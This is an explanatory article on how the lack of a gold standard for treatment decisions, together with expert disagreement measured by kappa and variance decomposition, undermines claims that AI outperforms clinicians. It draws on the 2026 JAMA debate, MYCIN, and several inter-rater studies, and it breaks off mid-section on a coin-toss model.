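# Why the lack of a gold standard makes it hard to show that AI outperforms clinical experts

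## What a gold standard is and why treatment decisions rarely have one

Medical AI systems use facts about a patient to suggest a diagnosis, tests to order, or a drug and its dose. Researchers have compared such advice with doctors' own since the 1970s, and many recent comparisons rate the AI's advice higher. These comparisons need a way to tell good advice from bad. A biopsy or an autopsy can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Treatment is harder to judge, because doctors who read the same chart often choose differently and no laboratory test can show which of them chose well. Anyone who wants to rank an AI system above those doctors therefore needs some other standard of correct treatment.

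### The *JAMA* article of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article, "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Its four authors think it probably will, and soon. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has investments in Curai and in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Medical Economics noted in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. At least two of the four stand to gain if regulators let AI treat patients unsupervised.

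Their case rests on studies published since January 2024 that compare physicians with AI. They argue that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, already match or beat physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. On prescribing, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates, reports appropriate treatment rates of 90% for a Google system and 37% for primary care physicians in simulated consultations. More provocatively, they question whether physicians should supervise AI. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing a human with a machine improved results where the human was the better of the two and worsened them where the machine was. Highly trained people tend to override algorithms even after hearing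 that the algorithm is more accurate. In an interview that Southwick published in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel argued that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. In a reply to a critic, they also point to human error, citing an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). The same article reports that the AMA sees potential in the tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. Whyte also rejected how the article making the claim divides up a doctor's work. "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" Whyte asked in an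 interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" because the cases were not real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes much of this, and told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical settings. Emanuel added that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, which is one reason to run such studies, and blamed the lack of them on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment.

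Some critics accept more of the claim than the AMA does. The physician Robert Wachter, who printed Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management once someone gives it a curated set of facts. He has doubts about what else physicians bring to the encounter and how much patients will keep valuing it.

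Most of this dispute is about how realistic the studies are, and better studies could settle much of it. But they would not by themselves settle what counts as the right treatment. The argument against having doctors supervise AI also depends on settling this, because we can show that a doctor made matters worse by overriding the AI only if we have established that the AI's choice was better.

### Gold standards and reference standards

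"Gold standard" has two meanings in medicine, and both appear in this debate. The first is the most trusted research method. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Whyte's objection, uses the phrase this way when it calls blinded experiments the gold standard of medical research. The second is the answer against which researchers check a test or a decision. *The Problem of Evaluation* defines this as "a generally accepted correct answer" with which one can compare the results of a new method. The chapter is by the Stanford team that built MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but blinding only keeps a judge from favouring humans or machines and doesn't establish what the right treatment was.

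The chapter's example is a new blood test for liver disease. Researchers take patients who have had both the blood test and a liver biopsy, then calculate the share of diseased patients the blood test flags (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients it clears (its specificity). If the two tests match well, future patients may be able to skip the biopsy. No committee has to judge the blood test, because the biopsy shows the present state of the liver and other doctors accept the result, even though a pathologist still has to read the slide.

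Where no such answer exists, researchers use a reference standard, which is the best available substitute for the truth in a given study and may itself be wrong. It may be the majority view of several specialists, a published guideline, or the diagnosis printed in a journal's case report, which the developers of the diagnostic program CADUCEUS used. The fourth task in the *JAMA* paper is what the epocrates synopsis calls "guideline-concordant prescribing", so its standard is the guideline. That is a sensible choice for common conditions, and a doctor who departs from a good guideline for no reason is probably making a mistake. But committees write guidelines with typical patients in mind, and departing from one may be better for an 85-year-old with failing kidneys.

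If a system scores 90% against a gold standard, the other 10% of its answers are wrong. If the score is against a reference standard instead, the system disagrees with the standard in 10% of cases, and either may be wrong in each.

### What proves correct, and what experts would say

In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team considers two possible gold standards: the answer that eventually turns out to be correct, and the answer a human expert calls correct when given the same information as the program. The team rejects the first for antibiotics, for reasons that also apply to most of medicine.

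Doctors often have to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. Suppose an AI program recommends drugs that cover the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a rare fifth one that none of the experts on the case expected. The drugs may not work against it, but anyone reasoning well from the facts available that day would have made the same choice, so it is hard to call the advice wrong. The patient's outcome is not a reliable test of the advice either, because some patients die of overwhelming infection despite the best available treatment, and some recover on the wrong antibiotic.

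A little arithmetic gives a feel for the noise. Take an invented case in which drug A cures 80% of patients with some infection, drug B cures 70%, and nothing else separates them. A is the right choice. Now treat one patient with A and another with B:

- The patient on A recovers and the patient on B does not with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The patient on B recovers and the patient on A does not with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
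- In the remaining 62% of such pairs the two patients fare the same.

The worse drug looks better in one pair out of seven, and most pairs favor neither drug. A trial would need roughly 290 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

No patient can receive two treatments from the same starting point, so the result of the treatment the doctor did not give stays unknown. This is the main reason treatment differs from diagnosis. Whether a liver is scarred is a fact on the day of the biopsy, but judging whether a patient got the right treatment requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different one. Outcomes can therefore serve as a standard for a way of treating many similar patients, provided the groups being compared are alike to begin with, but they cannot grade individual decisions.

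The team took the second candidate. They counted MYCIN's advice as correct whenever it matched the specialists' view, even if later events proved both wrong. That was a reasonable aim for a program meant to offer specialist-level advice, but it meant that the program could at best equal the specialists, because any departure from their view counted as an error, even one made for good reasons. The *JAMA* paper claims that AI did better than experts, so it needs a standard that can count an expert as wrong.

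### Why doctors disagree about treatment

Sometimes nobody knows which treatment works better. Trials often exclude people with several illnesses, but a doctor in an ordinary clinic may have to treat a patient who has four and already takes many drugs. Two doctors who extrapolate from different trials may well prescribe different drugs for that patient. One drug may be worse, but until a trial compares them in similar patients, neither doctor has misjudged the evidence.

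In other cases the evidence is good but doctors weigh it differently. Suppose that a blood thinner would cut an elderly patient's yearly risk of stroke from 5% to 2% and raise the yearly risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3% (again, invented figures). Among 100 such patients, the drug prevents three strokes and causes two bleeds each year. If a bleed is *w* times as bad as a stroke, the drug is worth giving when 2*w* is less than 3, or *w* is below 1.5. A doctor who thinks a bleed is half as bad as a stroke will prescribe it, and a doctor who thinks a bleed is twice as bad will not. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every fact. An AI system that estimated all four risks perfectly would still need a value for *w*, and the patient has the best claim to set it. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) relies on this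 point when it lists "balancing competing risks" among the duties that stay with physicians, along with fitting decisions to each patient's preferences and goals. Whether that work must stay with physicians is a separate question, since an AI system can also ask patients what they fear most.

Some treatment decisions are plain errors, as when a doctor overlooks an allergy, misreads a kidney test, or doesn't know that two drugs interact. A system that avoids such mistakes is clearly better in that respect. Emanuel and Baker-Butler think these errors are common. In the reply that Wachter printed, they cite the Beers Criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that are inappropriate for older people, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking such drugs. Much of that is probably bad prescribing, but some of it will come from doctors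 who know the list and decided with the patient that a sedative was worth the risk. A count of departures from the list includes both the errors and these deliberate choices.

Only error means that one doctor is wrong, but all three causes look the same in the data, where two doctors prescribe different treatments for the same patient. Researchers can catch some errors by looking for experts who contradict themselves, such as those who reject a treatment identical to one they had just proposed. In the MYCIN team's last study, such contradictions affected fewer than 5% of judgements, whereas two evaluators disagreed about four times in ten over whether a treatment was acceptable. Detectable carelessness therefore accounted for little of that disagreement, though the check misses doctors who make the same mistake every time.

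### The jobs experts do in an evaluation

Experts can have three roles in a study of an AI system. They can write the reference answers, and the researchers then count how often the system matches them. They can rate the system's advice as judges. They can also be the comparison group, handling the same cases so that researchers can score both. Rating can be more lenient than counting matches, because a judge may accept a treatment that differs from his or her own choice, while a count would record it as a miss.

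One study can use experts in several of these ways. In MYCIN's last evaluation, eight specialists from around the country first wrote down their own treatment for each patient, then judged ten sets of advice without knowing which one came from the computer. The other nine came from a comparison group at Stanford, ranging from a medical student to members of the infectious disease faculty. Keeping the judges separate from the Stanford group mattered because the team's first evaluation had drawn all its judges from Stanford, where the program was developed, and critics pointed out that prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region. Judges who share the developers' habits may rate a program's advice highly because it matches those habits.

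Similarly, in several of the studies behind the *JAMA* article, physicians decided that the AI had done better than physicians. Doctors can still be credible judges of an AI that outperforms other doctors, because recognising a good plan is easier than producing one in a short visit, and the judges may be specialists with time to read while the comparison group are generalists without it. This reasoning works well for overlooked allergies, but less well where the judges themselves would disagree, as they often do. *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a comparison of AI with treating doctors in which nearly 60% of the visits where the two differed needed a third physician to resolve the case.

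### Measuring agreement: kappa

The share of cases on which two doctors agree is a poor measure of how far they see things the same way, because some agreement comes free. Two doctors who prescribe antibiotics to nearly everyone will agree nearly all the time, even if each picks the exceptions by tossing a coin. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them chooses each option. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

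If two doctors each treat 90% of patients, they would both treat in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases by chance and both hold off in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree in 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Kappa is low because the doctors mostly disagree about which patients should go without the drug, which is the decision that takes some thought. Out of 200 patients, each doctor leaves 20 untreated, but only 5 of those 20 are the same people.

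Kappa depends on how evenly the choices are split. If the same two doctors each treated half their patients and still agreed in 85% of cases, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Kappa should therefore be read alongside the raw agreement and the treatment rates, and comparing kappas across studies with very different patients can mislead. Low values do occur in practice. The MYCIN evaluators agreed on 59% of judgements and accepted about 58.5% of the treatments they saw. If each had accepted treatments at that average rate, chance would have produced about 51% agreement, giving a kappa of roughly 0.16.

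Even a high kappa shows only that doctors agree, and a profession can agree on a treatment for decades and be wrong. A low kappa does not show whether doctors disagree because of missing evidence, different values or error.

### Taking "AI outperforms experts" apart

The phrase leaves four things open, and disputes like the one over the *JAMA* article often come from filling them in differently.

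According to Medical Economics, physicians in one of the studies that the article cites worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. An AI that outperforms them has done better than physicians relying on unaided memory and reasoning, but that result does not carry over to a specialist who can look things up and call a colleague.

Emanuel and the other authors claim that AI is superior at five cognitive tasks, and they leave surgery and childbirth to humans. Whyte, quoted in The Medical Republic, replied that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine is more than a collection of them. Both can be right, because a system could outperform clinicians at each of the five tasks when tested separately and still do badly when it has to decide which of them a worried patient needs.

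The physician Sumant Ranji argues that most of the studies measure processes, such as whether the doctor or the machine followed a guideline, and that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that some processes are only loosely related to patients' health (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*). His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. Whyte has since made a similar argument about hospitals that judge AI mainly by cost. He said in a November interview that they should ask, "Did we get better outcomes with these patients?" (Southwick, 2026, *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*).

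An AI system can outperform doctors under one standard and do worse than them under another. A program that follows guidelines exactly will get top marks for agreement with them, may get lower marks from specialists who make exceptions, and may or may not leave its patients healthier. The claim "AI treats patients better than doctors" can't be checked until it names a standard by which either could be wrong. Somebody could check a more specific claim, such as "In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged that a Google system chose appropriate treatment more often than primary care doctors did", by repeating the study.

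## How much clinicians disagree about the same case

Researchers can measure disagreement directly by sending the same case files to many clinicians, who answer separately. Most such studies concern diagnosis, but the few about treatment show that specialists often choose different treatments even when they have the same scans and laboratory results.

### Treatment plans for the same patient

Hospitals plan much of their cancer treatment at tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on one recommendation per patient. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, to the boards of 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria. In the median case, only a third of the boards backed the most popular plan. For a 69-year-old man with a tumour behind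 the knee, the boards made 18 different recommendations, one of which was amputation, and no more than two boards backed any one of them.

Some of these differences are small, such as whether chemotherapy comes before or after surgery. When the researchers merged plans that differed only in such details, the median share backing the most popular plan rose to 47.6%. Different guesses about what the patients wanted can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, because the files described every patient as fit and wanting the maximum treatment. Roohani and colleagues mainly blame a lack of trials comparing treatment sequences, along with habits that develop within each centre. Yet the boards rated their own internal consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average. An AI developer who took reference answers from any one of these hospitals would get a standard that looked almost undisputed, even though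 another hospital would have given a different one.

Roohani and colleagues describe a British study in which 12 centres reviewed 21 sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. In 11 cases, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure while others recommended palliative treatment.

Lung cancer boards agree somewhat more. Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020), in *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, had 11 Dutch boards assess the same ten patients. With treatments sorted into four broad groups, the boards agreed 57% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.43 if chance alone would produce 25% agreement. Some boards chose different treatments because they disagreed about how far the cancer had spread, but boards that agreed on the stage also differed on treatment.

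Clinicians also disagree outside cancer surgery. In the survey *Prescription Patterns for Pulmonary Vasodilators in the Treatment of Pulmonary Hypertension*, 76 clinicians decided how many drugs, from none to three, to give patients whose chronic lung disease had raised the blood pressure in their lungs. They agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.12).

Clinicians should agree more about whether a colleague's prescription is defensible than about what they would prescribe themselves. In *Inter-rater reliability assessment of antibiotic prescription quality*, Bystritsky, Gruenberg and colleagues (2023) asked 13 infectious disease physicians, trainees and pharmacists at a San Francisco hospital to review the live records of ten patients and judge whether the evidence supported each patient's antibiotics. All 13 approved of one regimen and only one rater approved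 of another, but most cases fell in between, and kappa was 0.27. With so few raters and patients, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.51. Still, the estimate is not much higher than the roughly 0.16 for MYCIN's evaluators, who also judged antibiotics.

These figures probably overstate disagreement in everyday practice. The Dutch team picked its patients because they were difficult, and the San Francisco patients had complicated illnesses. When four Danish hospitals reviewed 60 invented lung cancer cases, they disagreed on 16 of them, or 27%. But an AI that outperformed specialists would be most useful in hard cases, so a comparison that left them out would miss much of the AI's benefit.

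### Labels that decide treatment

Many treatment decisions depend on a judgement about how ill the patient is or what a tissue sample shows. Developers often train and test AI systems on these judgements, so disagreement among clinicians can carry over into the systems.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement among intensive care consultants and among AI models trained on their grades. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six measurements that included heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. Kappa among the consultants was 0.38. The researchers then trained one model on each consultant's grades and tested all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive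 care database. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Average kappa between pairs of models was 0.26, and the least similar pair agreed no more than expected by chance. The models agreed less about patients who were ready to leave (0.21) than about those who were dying (0.28), although consultants make discharge decisions more often.

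Carelessness does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. One consultant put two of the 60 snapshots in the middle grade, C, and six in E. Another put 22 in C and one in E. A model trained on either consultant's grades could reproduce them fairly well, which suggests that both consultants applied consistent rules. But when the two models graded the new patients, their kappa was only 0.27. Some of that divergence must come from the models, since 60 examples are very few to learn from, and most of the 11 models were poor at predicting which patients would leave and which would die.

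Models trained on the consultants' combined labels also performed poorly. One trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested against what happened to the patients. Another scored 0.44 after training on the majority label of only those consultants whose grades had been easiest to learn. With so little data, this is weak evidence for choosing experts this way, but it shows that adding more experts to a vote can make the result worse.

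Pathologists also disagree about biopsies, even though a biopsy is the textbook gold standard. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states to each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, which gave 6,900 readings. The reference standard came from a panel of three experts, who read every slide separately and then discussed the ones on which they differed. Before discussion, all three agreed on 75% of slides.

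The slides fell into four categories: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, a growth still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The table compares the participants' readings and the panel members' first readings with the panel's final diagnosis. The last column shows how often pathologists repeated their own diagnosis when they saw the same biopsy again after six months, in an earlier experiment that *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites.

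| Diagnosis | 115 pathologists agreeing with the panel | Panel members' first readings agreeing with the panel | Same pathologist, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% | not given |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

Agreement is high when the cells are plainly cancerous but falls to about half for atypia, which lies on a continuum between benign tissue and DCIS. Of the 2,070 readings of atypia slides, 719 were benign and 353 were DCIS. A woman whose atypia is read as DCIS may have surgery, radiotherapy or hormone treatment that she does not need.

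Elmore and colleagues warn that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients better than the participants' do, so the 48% is not necessarily an error rate. The last column also shows that pathologists repeat their own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, so they are not applying a fixed rule that differs from the panel's. Much of the disagreement probably comes from each pathologist reading the same slide differently from one day to the next, and averaging several readings per slide would remove some of it. Averaging would help less with the Glasgow consultants if each of them consistently applied their own rule.

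### Splitting disagreement into its sources

The largest attempt to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in clinicians' ratings concerns HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which AI replies are scored against criteria written by physicians. To check the scoring, 186 physicians judged whether particular replies met particular criteria. They made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Nearly all cases had two judges, and the judges disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since physicians said yes 77% of the time, that rate of disagreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.37.

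Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, applied a method called variance decomposition to these judgements. Code each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and treat every judgement as a sum:

judgement = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is how much more or less often a given physician says yes than the average physician does. The criterion effect is the same for a criterion, since some are easier to meet. The remainder is whatever these effects leave over. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so each part has a share:

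| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square roots of these figures show that a typical physician's rate of saying yes lies about 7 percentage points from the average, and a typical criterion's about 17 points. So harsh and lenient judges aren't a serious problem for HealthBench. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

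Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in physicians' judgement by counting the whole 81.8% as noise. Their breakdown of the variance has no term for the quality of the reply, so the 81.8% also includes differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised. With two judges per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. Subtracting the small physician effect leaves the noise, which by this rough calculation is a little over 70% of the 81.8%. The rest is variation between replies on which the physicians agreed.

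They also analysed what predicts whether two physicians will disagree. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, depending on the method. Medical specialty and the wording of the criterion were of little help. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model using simple features such as length identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two most useful predictors, missing information and a reply of middling quality, each explained about 3% of the disagreement.

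Most of the disagreement therefore depends on the pairing of physician and case. Two physicians who are equally strict overall will fail different replies. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show whether they would give the same judgment again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, from experiments with re-read breast biopsies, that physicians' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder.

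### More information, clearer definitions and time to talk

Some disagreement between clinicians may be avoidable if they get the missing facts or a chance to confer. For HealthBench, physicians separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Judges disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was ambiguous, and 28.0% of those where information was missing or the question was unclear.

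Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that gaps in information matter more than real medical uncertainty. That is plausible for judging chatbot replies, but it should not be extended to treatment, because two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a chatbot should admit the evidence is unclear. Also, nobody tested the conclusion by giving the physicians the missing facts and asking them again.

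The antibiotic ratings also suggest that specialists agree more when they have more information, in this case laboratory results. Kappa was 0.45 for patients whose laboratory cultures had grown an organism and 0.14 for the others. It was 0.53 for treatment aimed at a known infection and 0.12 for treatment begun on a best guess. But doctors often have to choose the first drug before the results arrive, which makes this disagreement hard to remove.

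In the Glasgow study, the researchers gave their models five hours of readings instead of one, and average kappa rose only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24 for patients who left alive and from 0.28 to 0.33 for those who died. Loosening the cut-offs for what counted as a prediction of death raised kappa for the patients who died to 0.59, much as merging similar plans had raised agreement between the sarcoma boards. The consultants never graded the patients again with more information, and Sylolypavan and colleagues leave the effect of a clearer task description to later work.

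*Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* (Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a Danish meeting in October 2024 where 52 specialists, in five regional teams, discussed and reassessed the 15 most disputed of the 60 invented lung cancer cases. The same radiologist and nuclear medicine specialist presented the scans to all the teams. The teams now agreed on the stage in ten cases, up from three, and on whether to aim for a cure in eight, up from none. They agreed fully on the treatment in only five. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the organisers had chosen the cases on which the hospitals had differed most.

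Some of the remaining disagreement was also avoidable. In three cases the teams could not agree on whether to aim for a cure because the file left out the patient's performance status, a standard score of general fitness. Only some hospitals could already offer a new combination of immunotherapy and chemotherapy before surgery, so different recommendations may have reflected what was available. Other disagreements, such as whether to add immunotherapy to radiotherapy and chemotherapy, look more like real differences of opinion about treatment.

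Shared rules can greatly increase agreement. Bystritsky and colleagues cite an earlier study of antibiotic reviews in which kappa started at 0.01, rose to 0.34 after discussion and passed 0.7 once the experts applied guidelines uniformly. But the experts were then answering a narrower question, because they could agree that a prescription broke the guideline and still disagree about whether it was wrong for the patient.

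Elmore and colleagues gave their pathologists no standard definitions, so their study can't show how much of the disagreement over atypia came from different definitions. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, got closer to an answer with 13 British and Irish breast pathology experts and ten slides chosen for their difficulty. In Britain, finding this kind of atypia leads to a further biopsy procedure and usually five years of annual mammograms, while its absence sends the woman back to routine screening. The experts agreed 64% of the time at first and 77% after two meetings. Kappa rose from 0.22 to about 0.5. (The paper reports a kappa of 0.6 after the meetings, but that figure appears to come from a more generous statistic, which stood at 0.33 before them.)

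The meetings showed that the experts disagreed about definitions. Some took a loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign against, and reviewing more slides would not have resolved this. After discussion, the experts agreed unanimously on two more slides but stayed split on six, and on two of those six the majority opinion reversed. On one, ten of 13 experts saw atypia before the meetings, but only three of nine did afterwards. An AI that gave the same answer both times would have been marked right against one majority label and wrong against the other. Follow-up can't show which majority was correct, because the researchers had chosen only women whose later tissue samples were benign, and the first biopsy could have removed any atypia.

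## What a score against disagreeing experts can show

When experts disagree, researchers often take the majority label as the reference standard and count how often an AI system matches it. The resulting score depends both on how accurate the system is and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the majority, so a system can outscore a clinician who is right more often.

### A panel of three

Suppose three experts answer a long list of yes/no questions, such as whether a patient needs antibiotics today. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. The example also assumes that every question has a right answer. Some treatment questions may not, because doctors may differ in how they weigh harms, but a score against the experts can mislead even when a right answer exists.

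The majority label is right when all three experts are right or when exactly two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel therefore gets 10.4% of the questions wrong. A machine that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on those questions and scores 89.6%. A machine that reproduces the majority label scores 100%, although it is wrong on about one question in ten.

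Now add an expert from outside the panel who is right 85% of the time, more often than any panel member. On yes/no questions, the outsider matches the majority label when both are right and also when both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.896 + 0.15 × 0.104 = 0.777

A machine that answers exactly like one panel member, A, misses the majority label only when the other two both contradict A. Either A is right and both others are wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032), or A is wrong and both others are right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128). These cases make up 16% of questions, so the machine scores 84%. That is six points higher than the outsider, even though the outsider is right more often.

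| Who answers | Right answers | Score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless machine | 100% | 89.6% |
| Copy of the majority label | 89.6% | 100% |
| Outside expert, better than the panel members | 85% | 77.7% |
| Copy of panel member A | 80% | 84% |
| Outside expert, as good as the panel members | 80% | 73.8% |

### How large a lead has to be

The score ranks people and machines correctly if their errors are all independent of the panel's. Someone who is right with probability *a* then scores 0.896*a* + 0.104(1 − *a*) = 0.104 + 0.792*a*. A higher *a* always gives a higher score, though five more points of accuracy add only about four points to the score. Anyone who is right more than half the time also scores below their true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a more general result of this kind, in which the score against pooled human labels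 is a lower bound on a machine's true accuracy. But the copy of member A scores 84% and is right only 80% of the time, so no such bound can hold for a machine that shares the panel's errors.

If nobody knows how the machine's errors overlap with the panel's, the score supports much weaker conclusions. A machine that repeats all the panel's mistakes has them counted as correct, while one that avoids them all has its correct answers in those cases counted as wrong. A machine's true accuracy can therefore be above or below its score by as much as the panel's error rate, 10.4 points. One machine is certain to be better than another only if it leads by more than twice that, 20.8 points, and few published comparisons report leads that large. In practice, researchers don't know the panel's error rate either, and estimating it requires statistical methods with their own assumptions.

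A very high score can be a sign that a machine shares the panel's errors. To score 95% against this panel, a machine must repeat the panel's mistakes on at least 5.4% of the questions, which is over half of all the mistakes the panel makes. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished talking, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates that 97.1% of them are correct, based on one person's judgement of 197 clips, and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model scored only 86%.

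### How a machine comes to share the panel's errors

The most direct way for a machine to gain an advantage over a doctor is to learn from the panel that writes the reference answers. If those experts also labelled the training data, the machine can pick up their habits along with their knowledge, while a doctor from another hospital has never seen how they handle borderline cases. Testing on new patients does not remove the advantage, because the panel's habits apply to them too.

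A machine that has never seen the panel's answers can still share its errors if both work from the same incomplete evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examine this for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In jaws from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed. Suppose a machine agrees with 90% of the lesions a dentist sees on such X-rays, and flags 2% of the teeth that the dentist passes. If it merely reproduces dentists' readings, the share of real disease it detects is

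0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

So a reported sensitivity of 90% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 26%. Alkhattab and Bokhary call this a scenario rather than a correction, because a machine might detect signs that dentists overlook. They also compare two studies of one commercial product family. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when judged against people reading the same X-rays and 47.9% when judged against three-dimensional scans, but the studies differed in other ways.

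Hiding the AI's answer from the dentist would not fix this, because the X-ray misleads them both. The same can happen with treatment. If a patient's chart leaves out a penicillin allergy, the AI and the panel may both recommend penicillin, and the study will count that as a success.

Even a moderate overlap between a test's errors and those of the reference can inflate the test's score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example of a test that detects 80% of typhoid cases, judged against a reference test that detects half of them. If the two tests' errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is the true 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%. In simulations for *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a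 fairly high score against an imperfect reference. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn that an imperfect reference can distort the comparison between two tests as well as the measured accuracy of each, as it does for the outsider and the copy of member A.

A machine can also gain from being consistent where people vary. Suppose that on every question 80% of all experts would give one answer, the typical one, and 20% would give the other. A machine that always gives the typical answer matches a three-member panel 89.6% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. A fourth expert gives it only 80% of the time and scores 73.8%. The machine leads by about 16 points whether or not the typical answer is right:

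- If the typical answer is right on 90% of questions, the machine is right 90% of the time and the expert 74%.
- If it is right on 60% of questions, the figures are 60% and 56%.
- If it is right on 40% of questions, the figures are 40% and 44%, so the machine is worse.

On most medical questions, the typical answer is probably right well over half the time, which would make consistency a real advantage. But the score can't show how large that advantage is, and the advantage might disappear on the treatment questions that specialists disagree about most.

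### The coin-toss model

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, start from the panel's votes instead of from an assumed truth. If four of five members back the majority label on some question, they treat another expert's answer as the toss of a coin that lands on that label 80% of the time. Over *N* questions on which a share *p* of the panel backed the majority label:

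expected accuracy = *p*, with standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

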